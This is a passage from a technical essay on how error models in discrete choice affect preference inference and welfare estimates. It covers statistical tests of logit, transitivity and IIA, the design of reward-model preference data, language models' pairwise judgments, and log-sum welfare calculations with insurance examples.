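Which option has the higher average utility can depend on the unit of measurement, as the paper's own example shows. Someone chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. Her utility for an amount m is m^α, where α fluctuates uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has the higher average utility, by 0.05. On this scale, an amount of 1 always has a utility of 1. If we rescale utility so that an amount of 20 always has a utility of 1, her choices stay the same, but the sure payment now has the higher average, also by about 0.05. Response times identify the option with the higher average only by supplying a unit, under which two utility gaps count as equal if they lead to equally fast decisions.

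The model also requires errors to average zero, which excludes systematic mistakes. If someone accepts a default instantly without thinking, the method treats her speed as evidence of a strong preference. With only two options, some version of the model fits any combination of choices and response times, so the data can't show that the assumptions are wrong.

The theorem can also apply to a population in which each person answers once, where a revealed preference means higher average utility. In the earlier example, 70% of users gained 1 from a new option, 30% lost 3, and 52.6% of choices favoured it although its average effect was negative. With response times, the method would not endorse the new option. Gaps larger than 3 would be about twice as common against it as for it, so most of the fastest decisions would be refusals. This requires that how quickly people generally decide is unrelated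 to what they want, so that fast thinkers don't count for more.

### Response times in preference learning

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies a similar idea to an algorithm for finding the best option from people's comparisons within a fixed budget. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence moves randomly but tends to drift towards the better option, and the person decides when it reaches the boundary for either option. Combining response times with choices improved the results on three real datasets.

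The gain was largest for strong preferences, and the mathematics of the model explains why. Score each choice as 1 or −1. The evidence ends at B times that score, and on average it ends at the drift times the decision time. Therefore

average score / average decision time = drift / B

When someone almost always picks the same option, her choices barely show how strong her preference is. If a stronger preference raises that option's share from 99% to 99.9%, the average decision time falls by about a third, which is much easier to detect than the small change in her choices.

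The method needs reliable timing, which is hard to get from crowd workers whose attention wanders. It also assumes the analyst knows how much of the response time people spend on things other than deciding. This could be a serious problem for language models, because a rater comparing two long answers may spend most of her time reading.

### Reasons, experts and easier decisions

Response times and the reasons people give for their choices are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. They help only if we assume something about how they relate to values. We would still need such an assumption if we could look inside the chooser. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if we knew that the program's variables represented what their names suggest.

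Asking people for their reasons assumes that they know them. A customer may remember that she never read the privacy form, which is evidence that she followed the default. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly also has serious conceptual problems.

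Researchers can also treat experts' choices as a guide to what other people would choose if they were better informed. This assumes that the experts choose well and want the same things as everyone else, at least after adjusting for characteristics such as age and income. Professional programmers, for example, may be good at spotting errors in a chatbot's code but want shorter explanations than beginners do.

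Goldin and Reck suggest making the decision easier and seeing who changes their answer. In a hypothetical extension of the privacy example, the company changes how it presents the choice, and permission rises from 40% to 45% under opt-in and falls from 65% to 50% under opt-out. Now 45% of customers give permission under either default and 50% refuse under either, so the consistent share has risen from 75% to 95%. Of the 20% who became consistent, a quarter want to share their data, compared with 53% of those who were already consistent. The bounds on the share of all customers who want to share their data narrow from 40–65% to 45–50%. The method also assumes that the change affects how carefully people choose but not what they want. That is more plausible for a shorter form than for one that also warns customers about privacy.

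## Whether data can tell error models apart

No number of choices can distinguish two error models that predict the same choice probabilities. For example, choices alone cannot distinguish a diner who prefers soup from one who prefers salad but tends to order what she likes less, if both order soup equally often. Most error models in use predict different probabilities for at least some sets of options, so data can distinguish them in principle. How much data this takes depends on how much the predictions differ and which comparisons the analyst has collected.

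### How many votes it takes

Suppose A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 70%. In a logit model the odds multiply, so the odds of A over C are (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, and A should beat C 84.5% of the time. In a probit model, a 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.524 standard deviations. The gap between A and C is twice that, so A should beat C 85.3% of the time.

With n votes on A and C, the observed share has a standard error of about √(0.85 × 0.15/n). Even if the analyst knows the other two rates exactly, the difference of 0.8 percentage points doesn't reach two standard errors until there are about 8,000 votes on that pair, and a test at the usual 5% level would still miss it about half the time. An analyst who had to estimate all three rates would need about 18,000 votes on each pair for the same precision.

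More lopsided pairs are more informative about the curve. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, logit predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time and probit predicts 99.5%. About 1,000 votes between A and C would be enough to tell the two models apart if the other two rates were known. But a little carelessness has the same effect as a different curve. If raters with normal errors also chose at random 1.6% of the time, they would pick A over C 98.8% of the time, the same rate that logit predicts.

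Gross failures of the logit model take much less data to detect. Suppose that preferences form a cycle, where A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 30% of the time. Three wins for A in ten votes against C would already be strong evidence against the logit model, which predicts three wins or fewer about once in 6,000 sets of ten. The model also fails for the careless chooser, who is right 90% of the time on every pair. It predicts that this chooser will pick A over C 98.8% of the time, and about 50 answers on that pair would show that this is too high.

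### Dropping an option

The best-known test of the logit model looks for failures of IIA. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, reasoned that if IIA holds, removing an option should not change the estimated coefficients. The analyst fits the model to everyone's choices, then drops one option and fits it again to the people who chose one of the others. For a single coefficient, the test statistic is

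T = (b₂ − b₁)² / (V₂ − V₁)

where b₁ and b₂ are the first and second estimates and V₁ and V₂ are their variances. The denominator is a difference because the first estimate uses all the data and is as precise as possible if the model is right. Any extra variance in the second estimate comes from the discarded choices. If the estimates differ by more than this extra variance can explain, the analyst rejects the model.

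Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. When they dropped the households without a dryer, the coefficient on running costs almost tripled, while the coefficient on purchase price stayed the same. The estimates from the full sample implied that households discounted future savings at about 120% a year, and those from the smaller sample implied about 40%. T was 20.9 for the six coefficients compared, and a correct model would produce a value above 16.8 only 1% of the time. But the test can't show why the model failed. Hausman and McFadden point out that the cause could be the IIA assumption, badly chosen explanatory variables, or both.

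They also tested plain logit against nested logit. In a simulated example with 1,000 observations, one version of the option-dropping test did about as well as the best of these tests, even though that test had the advantage of assuming the correct alternative model.

Later simulations were less encouraging. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, found that the rate of false alarms depended on how the explanatory variables were distributed, and concluded that tests based on dropping options are unsatisfactory for applied work. The analyst also has to choose which option to drop, and trying several raises the chance of a false alarm.

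*New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* (Fok and Paap, 2019) proposes a test that avoids this decision. If the logit model is right, then among people who chose either of two given options, the choice between those two follows a binary logit model with the same coefficients. Four options form six such pairs, which give more equations than coefficients, and the test checks whether one set of coefficients can satisfy them all. Fok and Paap simulated choices among four options with 400 to 10,000 observations, using logit, probit, nested logit and mixed logit as the true model. Their test had an accurate false-alarm rate and was generally the best at detecting when the logit model was wrong, while the option-dropping test's false-alarm rate was inaccurate even in fairly large samples. *Specification test on mixed logit models* (Hahn, Hausman and Lustig, 2020) extends the option-dropping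 test to mixed logit.

None of these tests works on ordinary reward-model data, because removing one response from a pair leaves no choice to analyse.

### Comparing two fitted models

When one model is a special case of another, economists usually use a likelihood-ratio test. The statistic is twice the difference between the two maximised log-likelihoods. If the simpler model is right, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. (Tests for a tremble need a different threshold, because a tremble rate can't be below zero.)

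The result of comparing two models can depend on the error model they share. In *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, Drichoutis and Lusk (2014) asked 100 Greek students to choose between pairs of gambles. The safer gamble paid €2 or €1.60 and the riskier one paid €3.85 or €0.10, with the chance of the higher prize rising from 10% to 100% over ten questions. Ten more questions used prizes five times as large. Drichoutis and Lusk excluded 16 students who failed a question in which one option was certain to pay more, which left 1,680 choices.

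They compared expected utility with rank-dependent utility, in which people may give too much or too little weight to some probabilities. They also fitted a mixture in which some choices follow one theory and the rest follow the other. They combined these with three error models. The first adds error to utility, the second is contextual utility, and the third, which economists call the Luce error, adds error to the logarithm of expected utility.

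Expected utility is rank-dependent utility without distorted probabilities. Whether the same choices provide evidence against it depends on the error model. With logistic error added to utility, the likelihood-ratio statistic for distorted probabilities is 1.7, below the 5% threshold of 3.8. The statistic is 27 with contextual utility and 103 with the Luce error, which is overwhelming evidence against expected utility. These statistics treat choices by the same student as independent, but Drichoutis and Lusk's own tests, which allow for correlation, also reject expected utility under the last two error models and not under the first.

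Contextual utility and the Luce error are not special cases of each other, so comparing them requires a test for non-nested models. One such test, by the econometrician Quang Vuong, uses the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give each observed choice. The statistic is the average difference multiplied by √n, where n is the number of choices, and divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the two models are equally close to the truth, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The test only compares the two models, so the better one can still be poor. The basic form of the test treats all choices as independent, which exaggerates the evidence when each person makes many of them.

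With expected utility and error added to utility, Vuong's test clearly favoured logistic errors over normal ones, with a statistic of 5.0. The average advantage was only 0.006 per choice, but it was very consistent. Separating the two curves took thousands of votes in the calculation above, but the gamble questions included some very lopsided choices, where the curves differ most, and the students also differed in their attitudes to risk. Both could make logistic errors fit better, even if no individual's errors were logistic. The result also depended on the rest of the model. With contextual utility, the test favoured logistic errors under expected utility and normal errors under rank-dependent utility. A significant result for one curve may therefore mean that the model is missing something else.

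### Predicting new choices

A model with more parameters always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as a simpler special case does, so Drichoutis and Lusk also compared how well the models predicted choices left out of the estimation. The table shows the log-likelihood of those choices, where values closer to zero mean better predictions.

| Error model | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility | Mixture |
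|---|---|---|---|
| Added to utility, normal | −759.0 | −759.4 | −724.8 |
| Added to utility, logistic | −747.6 | −747.7 | −731.1 |
| Contextual utility, normal | −733.9 | −714.0 | −705.6 |
| Contextual utility, logistic | −729.0 | −715.8 | −710.1 |
| Luce error | −759.8 | −707.1 | −707.2 |

Neither the theory of preference nor the error model consistently matters more here. Replacing expected utility with rank-dependent utility, which allows distorted probabilities, made no difference when the error was added to utility, but improved the score by 53 points with the Luce error. The Luce error was the worst choice under expected utility and the best under rank-dependent utility.

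The mixture with contextual utility and normal errors predicted best, and it also ranked first within the sample on the Akaike criterion, a common measure of fit. Rank-dependent utility with the Luce error ranked first on the Bayesian criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. These differences are small for a single choice. Within the sample, the typical probability that a model assigned to the actual choice ranged from 64% to 66%.

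Models that fit almost equally well could give very different estimates of risk aversion. Under expected utility, the estimate stayed between 0.58 and 0.68 whatever the error model. Under rank-dependent utility, it ranged from 0.65 with error added to utility to −0.50 with the Luce error. The negative value implies that people value each extra euro more than the last. The Luce version predicted much better than the other, but it scored almost the same as the best mixture, whose estimates were 0.41 for the choices that followed expected utility and −0.29 for the rest.

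In 1994 the economists John Hey and Chris Orme published an experiment in which 80 people each made 200 choices between gambles. They concluded that expected utility plus noise was a reasonable approximation of people's choices, and suggested that economists spend more time thinking about the noise. In 2002 Graham Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Robert Sugden compared random risk preferences, error added to utility and trembles, using two groups of 46 people who each made 90 choices. Rank-dependent utility with random preferences and a tremble fitted best. As people gained experience, trembles became rarer and behaviour moved closer to expected utility.

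Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five error models combined with different theories of preference. The results suggested that the choice of error model may be "far more consequential" for prediction than the choice between expected and rank-dependent utility.

The choices an analyst leaves out determine what a prediction test can detect. If she has votes on A against B and B against C, and leaves out a random tenth of them, a logit model will predict the missing votes well even if the voters are careless, because it has a free parameter for each pair. If she leaves out every vote on A against C, the model has to predict a new pair from the other two, and a wrong error model can lead to bad predictions. Leaving out people tests whether the model describes the range of tastes in the population, and leaving out a whole type of question, such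 as gambles with a different set of prizes, tests whether the same values and errors apply to it.

Hey and Orme's experiment suits this last kind of test because it used the same probabilities with four different sets of prizes. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox used simulations based on this experiment to test how well the true model would predict. The simulated people had fixed preferences, and the analyst used 100 choices from each person to predict 50 choices with new prizes. The true choice probabilities explained 60–70% of the variation between people in how often they chose the safer gamble. Estimates from the 100 choices explained barely 10%, even though the model was correct. Counting how often each person had previously chosen the safer gamble predicted much better than these estimates.

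Poor predictions for individuals are therefore weak evidence against an error model. A fairer benchmark is how well the model predicts when it is true. Researchers can measure this by simulating data from the fitted model, estimating the model again on the same number of simulated choices, and checking its predictions.

### Testing whether choices fit a single scale

Paired comparisons allow more direct tests, which range from strict to lenient. The logit model requires the log odds of choosing A over C to equal the log odds of A over B plus the log odds of B over C. Any model with one value per option and one increasing link function implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time.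 The careless chooser passes both transitivity tests but fails the logit test.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests of additivity for comparisons with numerical outcomes, such as the margin of victory in a match. They estimate one score per item by least squares, then sum the squared differences between the observed average margins and those predicted from the scores, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. If the total is larger than noise can explain, no set of scores fits.

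The test works only if the data contain closed triples, which are sets of three items where every pair has been compared. If people have compared only A with B, B with C and C with D, some set of scores always fits perfectly. In a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two inconsistent triples, the new test detected the problem 82% of the time. A classic method from 1940, which counts cycles among the majority winners, detected it 8% of the time. Counting cycles ignores how large the inconsistencies are and doesn't combine evidence across all the pairs.

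Singh and Davidov also sketch a version for the Bradley–Terry model, but consider it not fully satisfactory because it doesn't account for the votes being yes-or-no. Their main method could be useful where raters say how much better one response is, if the analyst is willing to treat those answers as numbers.

A developer who only wants to rank responses may be more interested in evidence that a ranking exists. Most tests assume transitivity, so a failure to reject it may just mean that there were too few votes. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead assumes that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting that assumption is evidence for transitivity. For each triple, the test measures how badly the votes fit the nearest set of probabilities that would violate weak transitivity. The triple that fits a violation best determines the result.

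Suppose A beats B in 14 of 20 votes, B beats C in 14 of 20, and A beats C in 17 of 20. In the nearest violation, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A still beats C. The statistic is 6.6, above the 5% threshold of 4.2, so the analyst can conclude that the three options have a consistent order. The threshold stays the same with more options, but more triples have to pass the test, so the analyst needs more votes or wider margins. The test also assumes that votes are independent and that every pair gets the same number of votes.

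Passing Toyoda's test supports methods that need only the order of the options, but it isn't evidence about the sizes of the gaps between them. Failing to find an order doesn't show that any rater is inconsistent. If a third of raters rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A.

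### Language models' own choices

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, which makes repeated votes cheap and lets researchers test the error model much more thoroughly. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. They saw each pair in both orders and with four wordings, several times each.

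Chawla and colleagues tested whether any single ranking with any increasing link could explain the answers:

1. They calculated each item's average win rate.
2. They fitted the best non-decreasing curve from the difference between two items' average win rates to the probability that one beats the other.
3. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve.
4. They measured how far each set fell short of strong transitivity, averaged over all triples, and compared the real shortfall with the simulated ones.

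The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. This held in separate analyses of each wording and order, so sensitivity to the prompt can't explain it. With so many answers, though, even a departure too small to matter can be statistically significant. The typical excess in these separate analyses ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

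The test is also less general than "any link" suggests. It uses differences in average win rates as a proxy for differences in value, which Chawla and colleagues justify only when the values are close together compared with the noise. It also covers only errors that are independent and have the same distribution for every item. Someone choosing between Rome, Paris and Paris plus a dollar can violate strong transitivity even with one coherent set of values, because her errors for the two Paris trips are almost identical.

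Chawla and colleagues propose that each language model contains several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. They fitted a mixture of logit models with trembles and used it to predict pairs they had left out. In most cases it did at least as well as a single logit model, with the largest gains on half-lives and car dilemmas. They acknowledge that their data can't separate several rankings from correlated errors. The factual questions also show that several rankings need not mean several sets of values. Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, came third among the 50 cities in two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers and 41st in the main one.

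### What one vote per pair leaves untested

A typical set of human preference data contains one vote on one pair of responses for each prompt. If every response had its own score, a logit model could fit such data perfectly by giving each winner a higher score than the loser. The data never include all three pairs among three responses, so the analyst can't test whether score differences add up. No pair gets repeated votes either, so the analyst can't separate disagreement between people from fluctuation in one person's choices.

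Closed triples with one vote per pair help only a little in telling error models apart. If the true preference rates are 70%, 70% and 84.5%, single votes will form a cycle in 15% of triples even though the logit model is exactly right. Singh and Davidov show that with one numerical comparison per pair, the analyst can't test for inconsistency without extra information, such as the size of the noise or a set of items known to be consistent. With yes-or-no votes, the analyst could compare the number of cycles with the number a fitted model predicts, but this requires comparing each response with many others.

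The developer can still check whether responses predicted to win 80% of the time do so in new data, but this tests the error model and the reward model together. If the responses win only 70% of the time, the error model may be wrong, the reward model may have misjudged the responses, or the new raters may have different tastes.

A developer could test much more by collecting a small, separate set of comparisons. For each of 100 prompts, she could take three responses and have the same 30 raters judge all three pairs, for a total of 9,000 votes. The table shows what each part of this design, with a few additions, would let her test.

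| What to collect | What it tests |
|---|---|
| All three pairs among three responses | Whether log odds add up, and whether there are cycles |
| An identifier for each rater | Whether cycles and odd rates come from disagreement |
| The same pair again for the same rater, later and in the other order | How much a rater's answers fluctuate, and whether position affects them |
| Some triples with very unequal responses | Trembles |
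| All three responses shown at once, to some raters | Whether IIA holds |
| Some raters and prompts left out of the estimation | Whether the model predicts for new people and new topics |

Random answers are much easier to detect when the responses are clearly unequal. Suppose raters follow a logit model but answer at random 10% of the time. If the better response wins 70% of the votes in both of the closer pairs, the best response beats the worst one percentage point less often than a pure logit model would predict, and detecting that gap would take about 10,000 votes on each pair. If the better response wins 90% of the votes in the closer pairs, the gap is four points, and about 130 votes per pair are enough. Researchers could pool these votes from several such triples.

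Even a small number of repeated questions can reveal stable disagreement between raters. If 70% of votes favour one response and all raters have the same probability of choosing it, a rater's two answers should match 58% of the time. With about 70 repeated questions, a match rate of 70% would be two standard errors above that. But repetition can change behaviour. Wilcox notes that in several gambling experiments, including Hey and Orme's and one that Ballinger and Wilcox published in 1997, people moved towards safer choices as they repeated the task, probably because their choices became less noisy. A developer should therefore record when each answer was given and check whether the error rate falls over time.

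This design would still be far too small to separate logit from probit. If all 100 triples had rates of about 70% and 70%, their 3,000 votes per pair would be enough to detect an average departure from the logit prediction of about two percentage points, but the logit and probit predictions differ by less than half of that.

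## How far a wrong error model distorts welfare estimates

Choice data rarely show whether logit or probit is the better model, but using the wrong one usually has little effect on welfare estimates. A much larger distortion can come from misjudging whether the random part of utility is something people value or a mistake they make, which choices alone don't reveal. The standard welfare formula in economics assumes that people value it.

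### The log-sum formula

Suppose option i has a systematic value of vᵢ dollars and a Gumbel random part with scale σ, also in dollars. A person takes the option with the highest total. The chance that this highest total is below x is the product of the chances that each total is below x:

∏ᵢ exp(−exp(−(x − vᵢ)/σ)) = exp(−exp(−(x − L)/σ)), where L = σ log Σᵢ exp(vᵢ/σ)

The highest total therefore has the same distribution as a single random part, shifted up by L. Its average is L plus a constant that is the same for every set of options. When a policy adds, removes or changes an option, the change in L is the average gain or loss per person. Economists call L the log-sum. (If the analyst has estimated values in units of utility, she divides by the coefficient on money.)

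Kenneth Small and Harvey Rosen set out this approach to welfare in 1981. Bhattacharya (2013), in *Nonparametric Welfare Analysis for Discrete Choice*, points out that they assumed the good is such a small part of people's budgets that a change in its price doesn't affect them the way a change in income would. That assumption is reasonable for bus fares but less so for college tuition.

The formula also counts the whole random part as welfare, so duplicating an option appears to make people better off. With a single option worth v, the log-sum is v. Adding an exact duplicate raises it to v + σ log 2, a gain of 0.69σ, because the formula includes the better of two random draws for each person. In a town where the bus is the only way to travel and σ is $10 a trip, painting half the buses red would appear to be worth $6.90 a trip to every passenger.

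### One set of choices, opposite advice

An employer offers two insurance plans. Plan A is worth $100 a year more than plan B to the average employee, yet 30% choose B. Should the employer drop B?

If the 30% who chose B made a mistake, each of them loses $100, so removing B gains $30 per employee. If they instead have tastes the analyst can't see, and a logit model describes those tastes, the scale σ is $118, because 100/118 is the log of 70/30. The log-sum is then $142 above the value of B alone when both plans are on offer and $100 above it when only A is, so removing B costs $42 per employee. In this model, removing an option that a share s of people choose costs −σ log(1 − s) per person.

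The $42 average comes entirely from the employees who chose B, who would lose an average of $140 each. For that to be true, their unobserved reasons for preferring B must be worth an average of $240, which leaves $140 after subtracting the $100. If that seems implausible for two otherwise similar plans, the analyst has a reason to doubt the formula, however well the model fits.

The table adds two further readings of the same choices.

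| Why 30% choose B | Effect of removing B, per employee |
|---|---|
| Unobserved tastes, logit | Loss of $42 |
| Unobserved tastes, probit | Loss of $36 |
| Mistakes | Gain of $30 |
| Mistakes, because comparing plans takes effort | Gain of $40 |

Replacing the Gumbel distribution with a normal one changes the welfare estimate by $6, while treating the random term as mistakes instead of tastes changes it by $72 and reverses the advice. The last row uses Matějka and McKay's rational inattention model, for employees who start out with no idea which plan is better. It produces the same 70% and 30% choice shares, but removing B also saves employees about $10 worth of effort in comparing the plans. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would not rank A and B if the same people sometimes chose A and sometimes B.

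The random part probably contains both taste and error. Suppose a fraction θ of it is real value to the employee and the rest is misperception. Removing B then costs 72θ − 30 dollars, so the employer should keep B if θ is above about 0.42. The choice shares alone don't show whether it is.

Under the taste reading, noisier choices also make a menu look more valuable. If a badly rewritten brochure raised the share of employees choosing B from 30% to 40%, with neither plan changed, the estimated logit scale would rise to $247 and the estimated cost of removing B would triple to $126. But if the additional employees chose B out of confusion, B would be doing more harm than before.

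### Health insurance and what employees knew

*Health Insurance for "Humans"* (Handel and Kolstad, 2013 working paper; published in a journal in 2015) is the best-known attempt to separate the two explanations with data. It uses data from an American firm with about 55,000 employees and two main health plans. One plan covered nearly everything. The other gave a family $3,750 up front but made it pay the first $3,750 of its medical bills, then 10% of the rest, until it had paid $6,250 in total. A family in the second plan could therefore end the year anywhere from $2,500 worse off to $3,750 better off than in the first. Both plans gave access to the same doctors and treatments.

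Only 17% of employees chose the second plan in 2012. Handel and Kolstad calculated that 60% would have been financially better off in that plan in 2011 if they had made typical use of its tax-free savings account, or 35% if they had put in no money of their own. A model that explains choices only by health risk and attitudes to risk can fit this behavior only if employees are assumed to be extremely cautious.

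Handel and Kolstad had a survey they could link to each employee's choices and medical claims, which most analysts lack. It went to 4,500 employees, and 1,661 replied. About 20% wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. Others expected the second plan to involve more paperwork. Handel and Kolstad then estimated a model with risk aversion alone, a model that added inertia (the tendency to stay in last year's plan), and a full model that added the survey answers.

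They used each model to value abolishing the comprehensive plan, which the firm later did. The second column of the table shows the loss an average employee would accept in a gamble with an even chance of winning $1,000. The other columns show the policy's average cost to the employees it would move out of that plan.

| Model | Acceptable loss in the gamble | Total cost of the policy | Part due to greater risk |
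|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion only | $367 | $1,237 | $511 |
| With inertia | $813 | $874 | $148 |
| With inertia and survey answers | $920 | $788 | $62 |

The estimated cost of bearing more risk falls by a factor of eight from the first row to the last. The total falls by only about a third, because $726 of it is money the employees would expect to lose even if risk didn't bother them, and that amount is the same in every model.

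Handel and Kolstad also had to decide whether the frictions in the full model should count toward welfare. Together, the frictions lowered the average employee's valuation of the second plan by $1,787. Handel and Kolstad left this amount out of the welfare calculation because, they reasoned, a false belief about doctors does no harm to someone who has been moved to a plan with the same doctors. Counting it as a taste would have added roughly that amount to the cost of the policy, far more than the whole range in the table. Paperwork is the hardest friction to classify, because if it really is worse in the second plan, employees suffer it after the switch, and the main estimates leave that out. Even this model keeps a small random term, which Handel and Kolstad follow convention and count as welfare.

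The choice of model affected whether the policy appeared justified. The policy was meant to discourage wasteful medical spending, so Handel and Kolstad calculated how strongly spending would have to respond to the price patients pay for the savings to justify the switch. Assuming the care that employees gave up was pure waste, the required elasticity was 0.280 with risk aversion alone, 0.197 with inertia and 0.178 in the full model. An experiment by the RAND Corporation had estimated 0.18, which narrowly supported the switch under the full model but not under the other two.

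This comparison overstates how much the error model affects the case for the switch, because the thresholds count the money employees lose as a cost to society, although the firm gains it. Even if employees were risk-neutral, so that the switch only transferred money, the calculation would require an elasticity of 0.164 to justify it. If only the cost of risk counts, the thresholds drop to roughly 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01, and the switch is justified under all three models at an elasticity of 0.18. The estimate of how much the switch hurts employees still depends on the error model, which matters if the firm means to compensate them.

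### Using one set of choices to judge another

When no survey is available, economists can estimate people's risk preferences from one task and use them to judge their decisions in another. Harrison and Ng (2016) do this for insurance in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*. Given a person's risk preferences and her beliefs about the chance of a loss, the analyst can calculate the guaranteed amount of money she would value as much as being insured, and the amount she would value as much as being uninsured. The first amount minus the second is her gain or loss from buying insurance. A high purchase rate therefore does not prove that a product benefits its buyers, because some may have paid more than the cover was worth to them.

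Whether an insurance purchase counts as a mistake depends on the household's estimated risk preferences, which depend on the error model. Take a household with $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing $800. Apesteguia and Ballester's two error models put average risk aversion in the Danish data at 0.66 and 0.75, which makes full insurance worth $119 and $126 to the household. The verdict therefore differs only for premiums between those two figures. For the most cautious fifth of subjects, the estimates are 1.46 and 1.87, which imply values of $202 and $264. At a premium of $230, buying insurance is a $28 mistake under the first estimate and a $34 gain under the second.

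In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, Gao, Harrison and Tchernis also found that the estimation method affects the evaluation of insurance purchases. They used Bayesian methods, which combine each person's choices with prior information. In a hierarchical version, the prior comes from the other people in the sample, which helps when each person has answered only a few questions.

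All this work makes the questionable assumption that choices in the first task are the better guide to what people want. An experiment on index insurance shows why this matters. Index insurance pays out when some public measure, such as rainfall, crosses a threshold, so a farmer can lose her crop and receive nothing. She faces a compound risk, one chance event on top of another. *Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance* (2016) concludes that this feature lowers the welfare people get from their choices, partly because they can't process compound risks properly. That conclusion follows if people's aversion to compound risk comes from miscalculating it. If they simply dislike such risks, someone who turns down the insurance has chosen well, and an analyst who treats her refusal as an error and corrects it would push her into a contract she doesn't want.

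### Options that turn out differently

Sometimes the analyst knows exactly what people got wrong, because a product differed from its description. *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ* (Train, 2015) explains how to adapt the log-sum to this case. People choose according to the values they anticipate, so the analyst starts from the log-sum of those values. She then adds, for each option, the difference between its actual and anticipated value, multiplied by the share of people who choose it.

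Suppose plan B in the earlier example carries a hidden fee of $100. Employees don't know about it, so 30% still choose B, and average welfare is the log-sum of $142 minus 0.3 × $100, or $112. Removing B now costs $12 per employee instead of $42, and would be better than keeping it only if the fee were above $140. If employees had known about the $100 fee, 16% would have chosen B anyway, and average welfare would have been $120. Not knowing about the fee therefore costs $8 per employee, although employees pay an average of $30 in hidden fees. The difference between these two amounts matters when a court assesses damages for false advertising, one of the uses Train has in mind.

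The correction covers only mistakes about attributes the analyst can measure. It still treats everything in the random part as taste, so a plan with lower value and a hidden fee can appear worth keeping.

### The cost of noisy choices

At the other extreme, an analyst can treat all randomness in choices as error. *Deciphering the Noise* (Alekseev, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) did this for choices between gambles by a sample of the Danish population, estimating preferences and noise together and then calculating what the noise cost people in money. The costs were small compared with everyday economic activity but considerable compared with the stakes in the experiment. They were higher for people who were older, less educated or poorer.

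Interpreting noise in choices as mistakes is fairly convincing for gambles, because a gamble on a screen has no features beyond its prizes and probabilities, which leaves little room for unobserved tastes. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) supports this interpretation with a large set of experimental data, in which the noise in people's decisions responded to the costs and benefits of effort. There is no reason to expect tastes to do that. The argument is weaker for homes, jobs or commutes, which have many features that matter to people but are missing from the analyst's data.

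Even an analyst who is sure that people are making mistakes needs the right error model to predict their losses when the stakes change. In a logit model with scale σ, a gap in value of d leads to an average loss of d/(1 + exp(d/σ)). This loss never exceeds 0.28σ because, at large gaps, the probability of a mistake falls faster than the gap grows. In a tremble model, the probability of a mistake is fixed, so the average loss grows in proportion to the gap. Both models can fit data in which 30% of employees choose a plan that is $100 worse. If the gap grew to $1,000, the logit model, with a scale of $118, would predict an average loss of 21 cents per employee, while the tremble model would predict $300.

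An experiment with small prizes is a poor basis for judging how much people lose through mistakes in choosing a pension or a mortgage, unless it varies the stakes enough to show how quickly mistakes disappear as the stakes rise.

### Welfare without an error distribution

Bhattacharya's work offers an escape from part of the problem. Instead of assuming a distribution for the random part, the analyst looks at how demand changes with price. An employee would lose more than $50 from the removal of plan B if, and only if, she would still choose B after its price rose by $50. The share of employees who lose more than any given amount is therefore the share who would choose B at a surcharge of that amount. Adding these shares up gives the average loss:

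average loss = ∫ q(p + a) da over all positive a

where p is the current price of B and q is the share who choose it at each price. This is the area under the demand curve. The loss here is the cut in income that would hurt as much as losing the option, if other prices stay the same. The compensation that would make up for the removal afterwards is a slightly different amount, because it requires knowing what people would choose at higher incomes.

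Bhattacharya proved the underlying result for price changes. The only substantive assumption about utility is that it rises continuously with the money a person has left after paying. The result allows people to differ in any number of ways and income to affect their choices. *Empirical welfare analysis for discrete choice* (Bhattacharya, 2018) extends the result to several simultaneous price changes and to the removal of an option.

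In the insurance example, suppose the share choosing B would fall from 30% to 15% with a $50 surcharge, to 5% with $100 and to zero with $150. If the share falls in a straight line between these points, the area under the curve is $17.50, less than half of the logit model's $42. The logit figure is higher because the model assumes a long tail of employees who would pay far more to keep B. It predicts that 11% would still choose B at a surcharge of $150.

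Bhattacharya compares the two approaches using data on 1,182 people who fished in Southern California from the beach, a pier, a private boat or a charter boat. The table shows the estimated average losses at an income of $4,000 a month.

| Change | Flexible demand curve (95% interval) | Log-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ban private boats | $536 ($292 to $705) | $1,212 |
| Ban charter boats | $588 ($582 to $592) | $280 |
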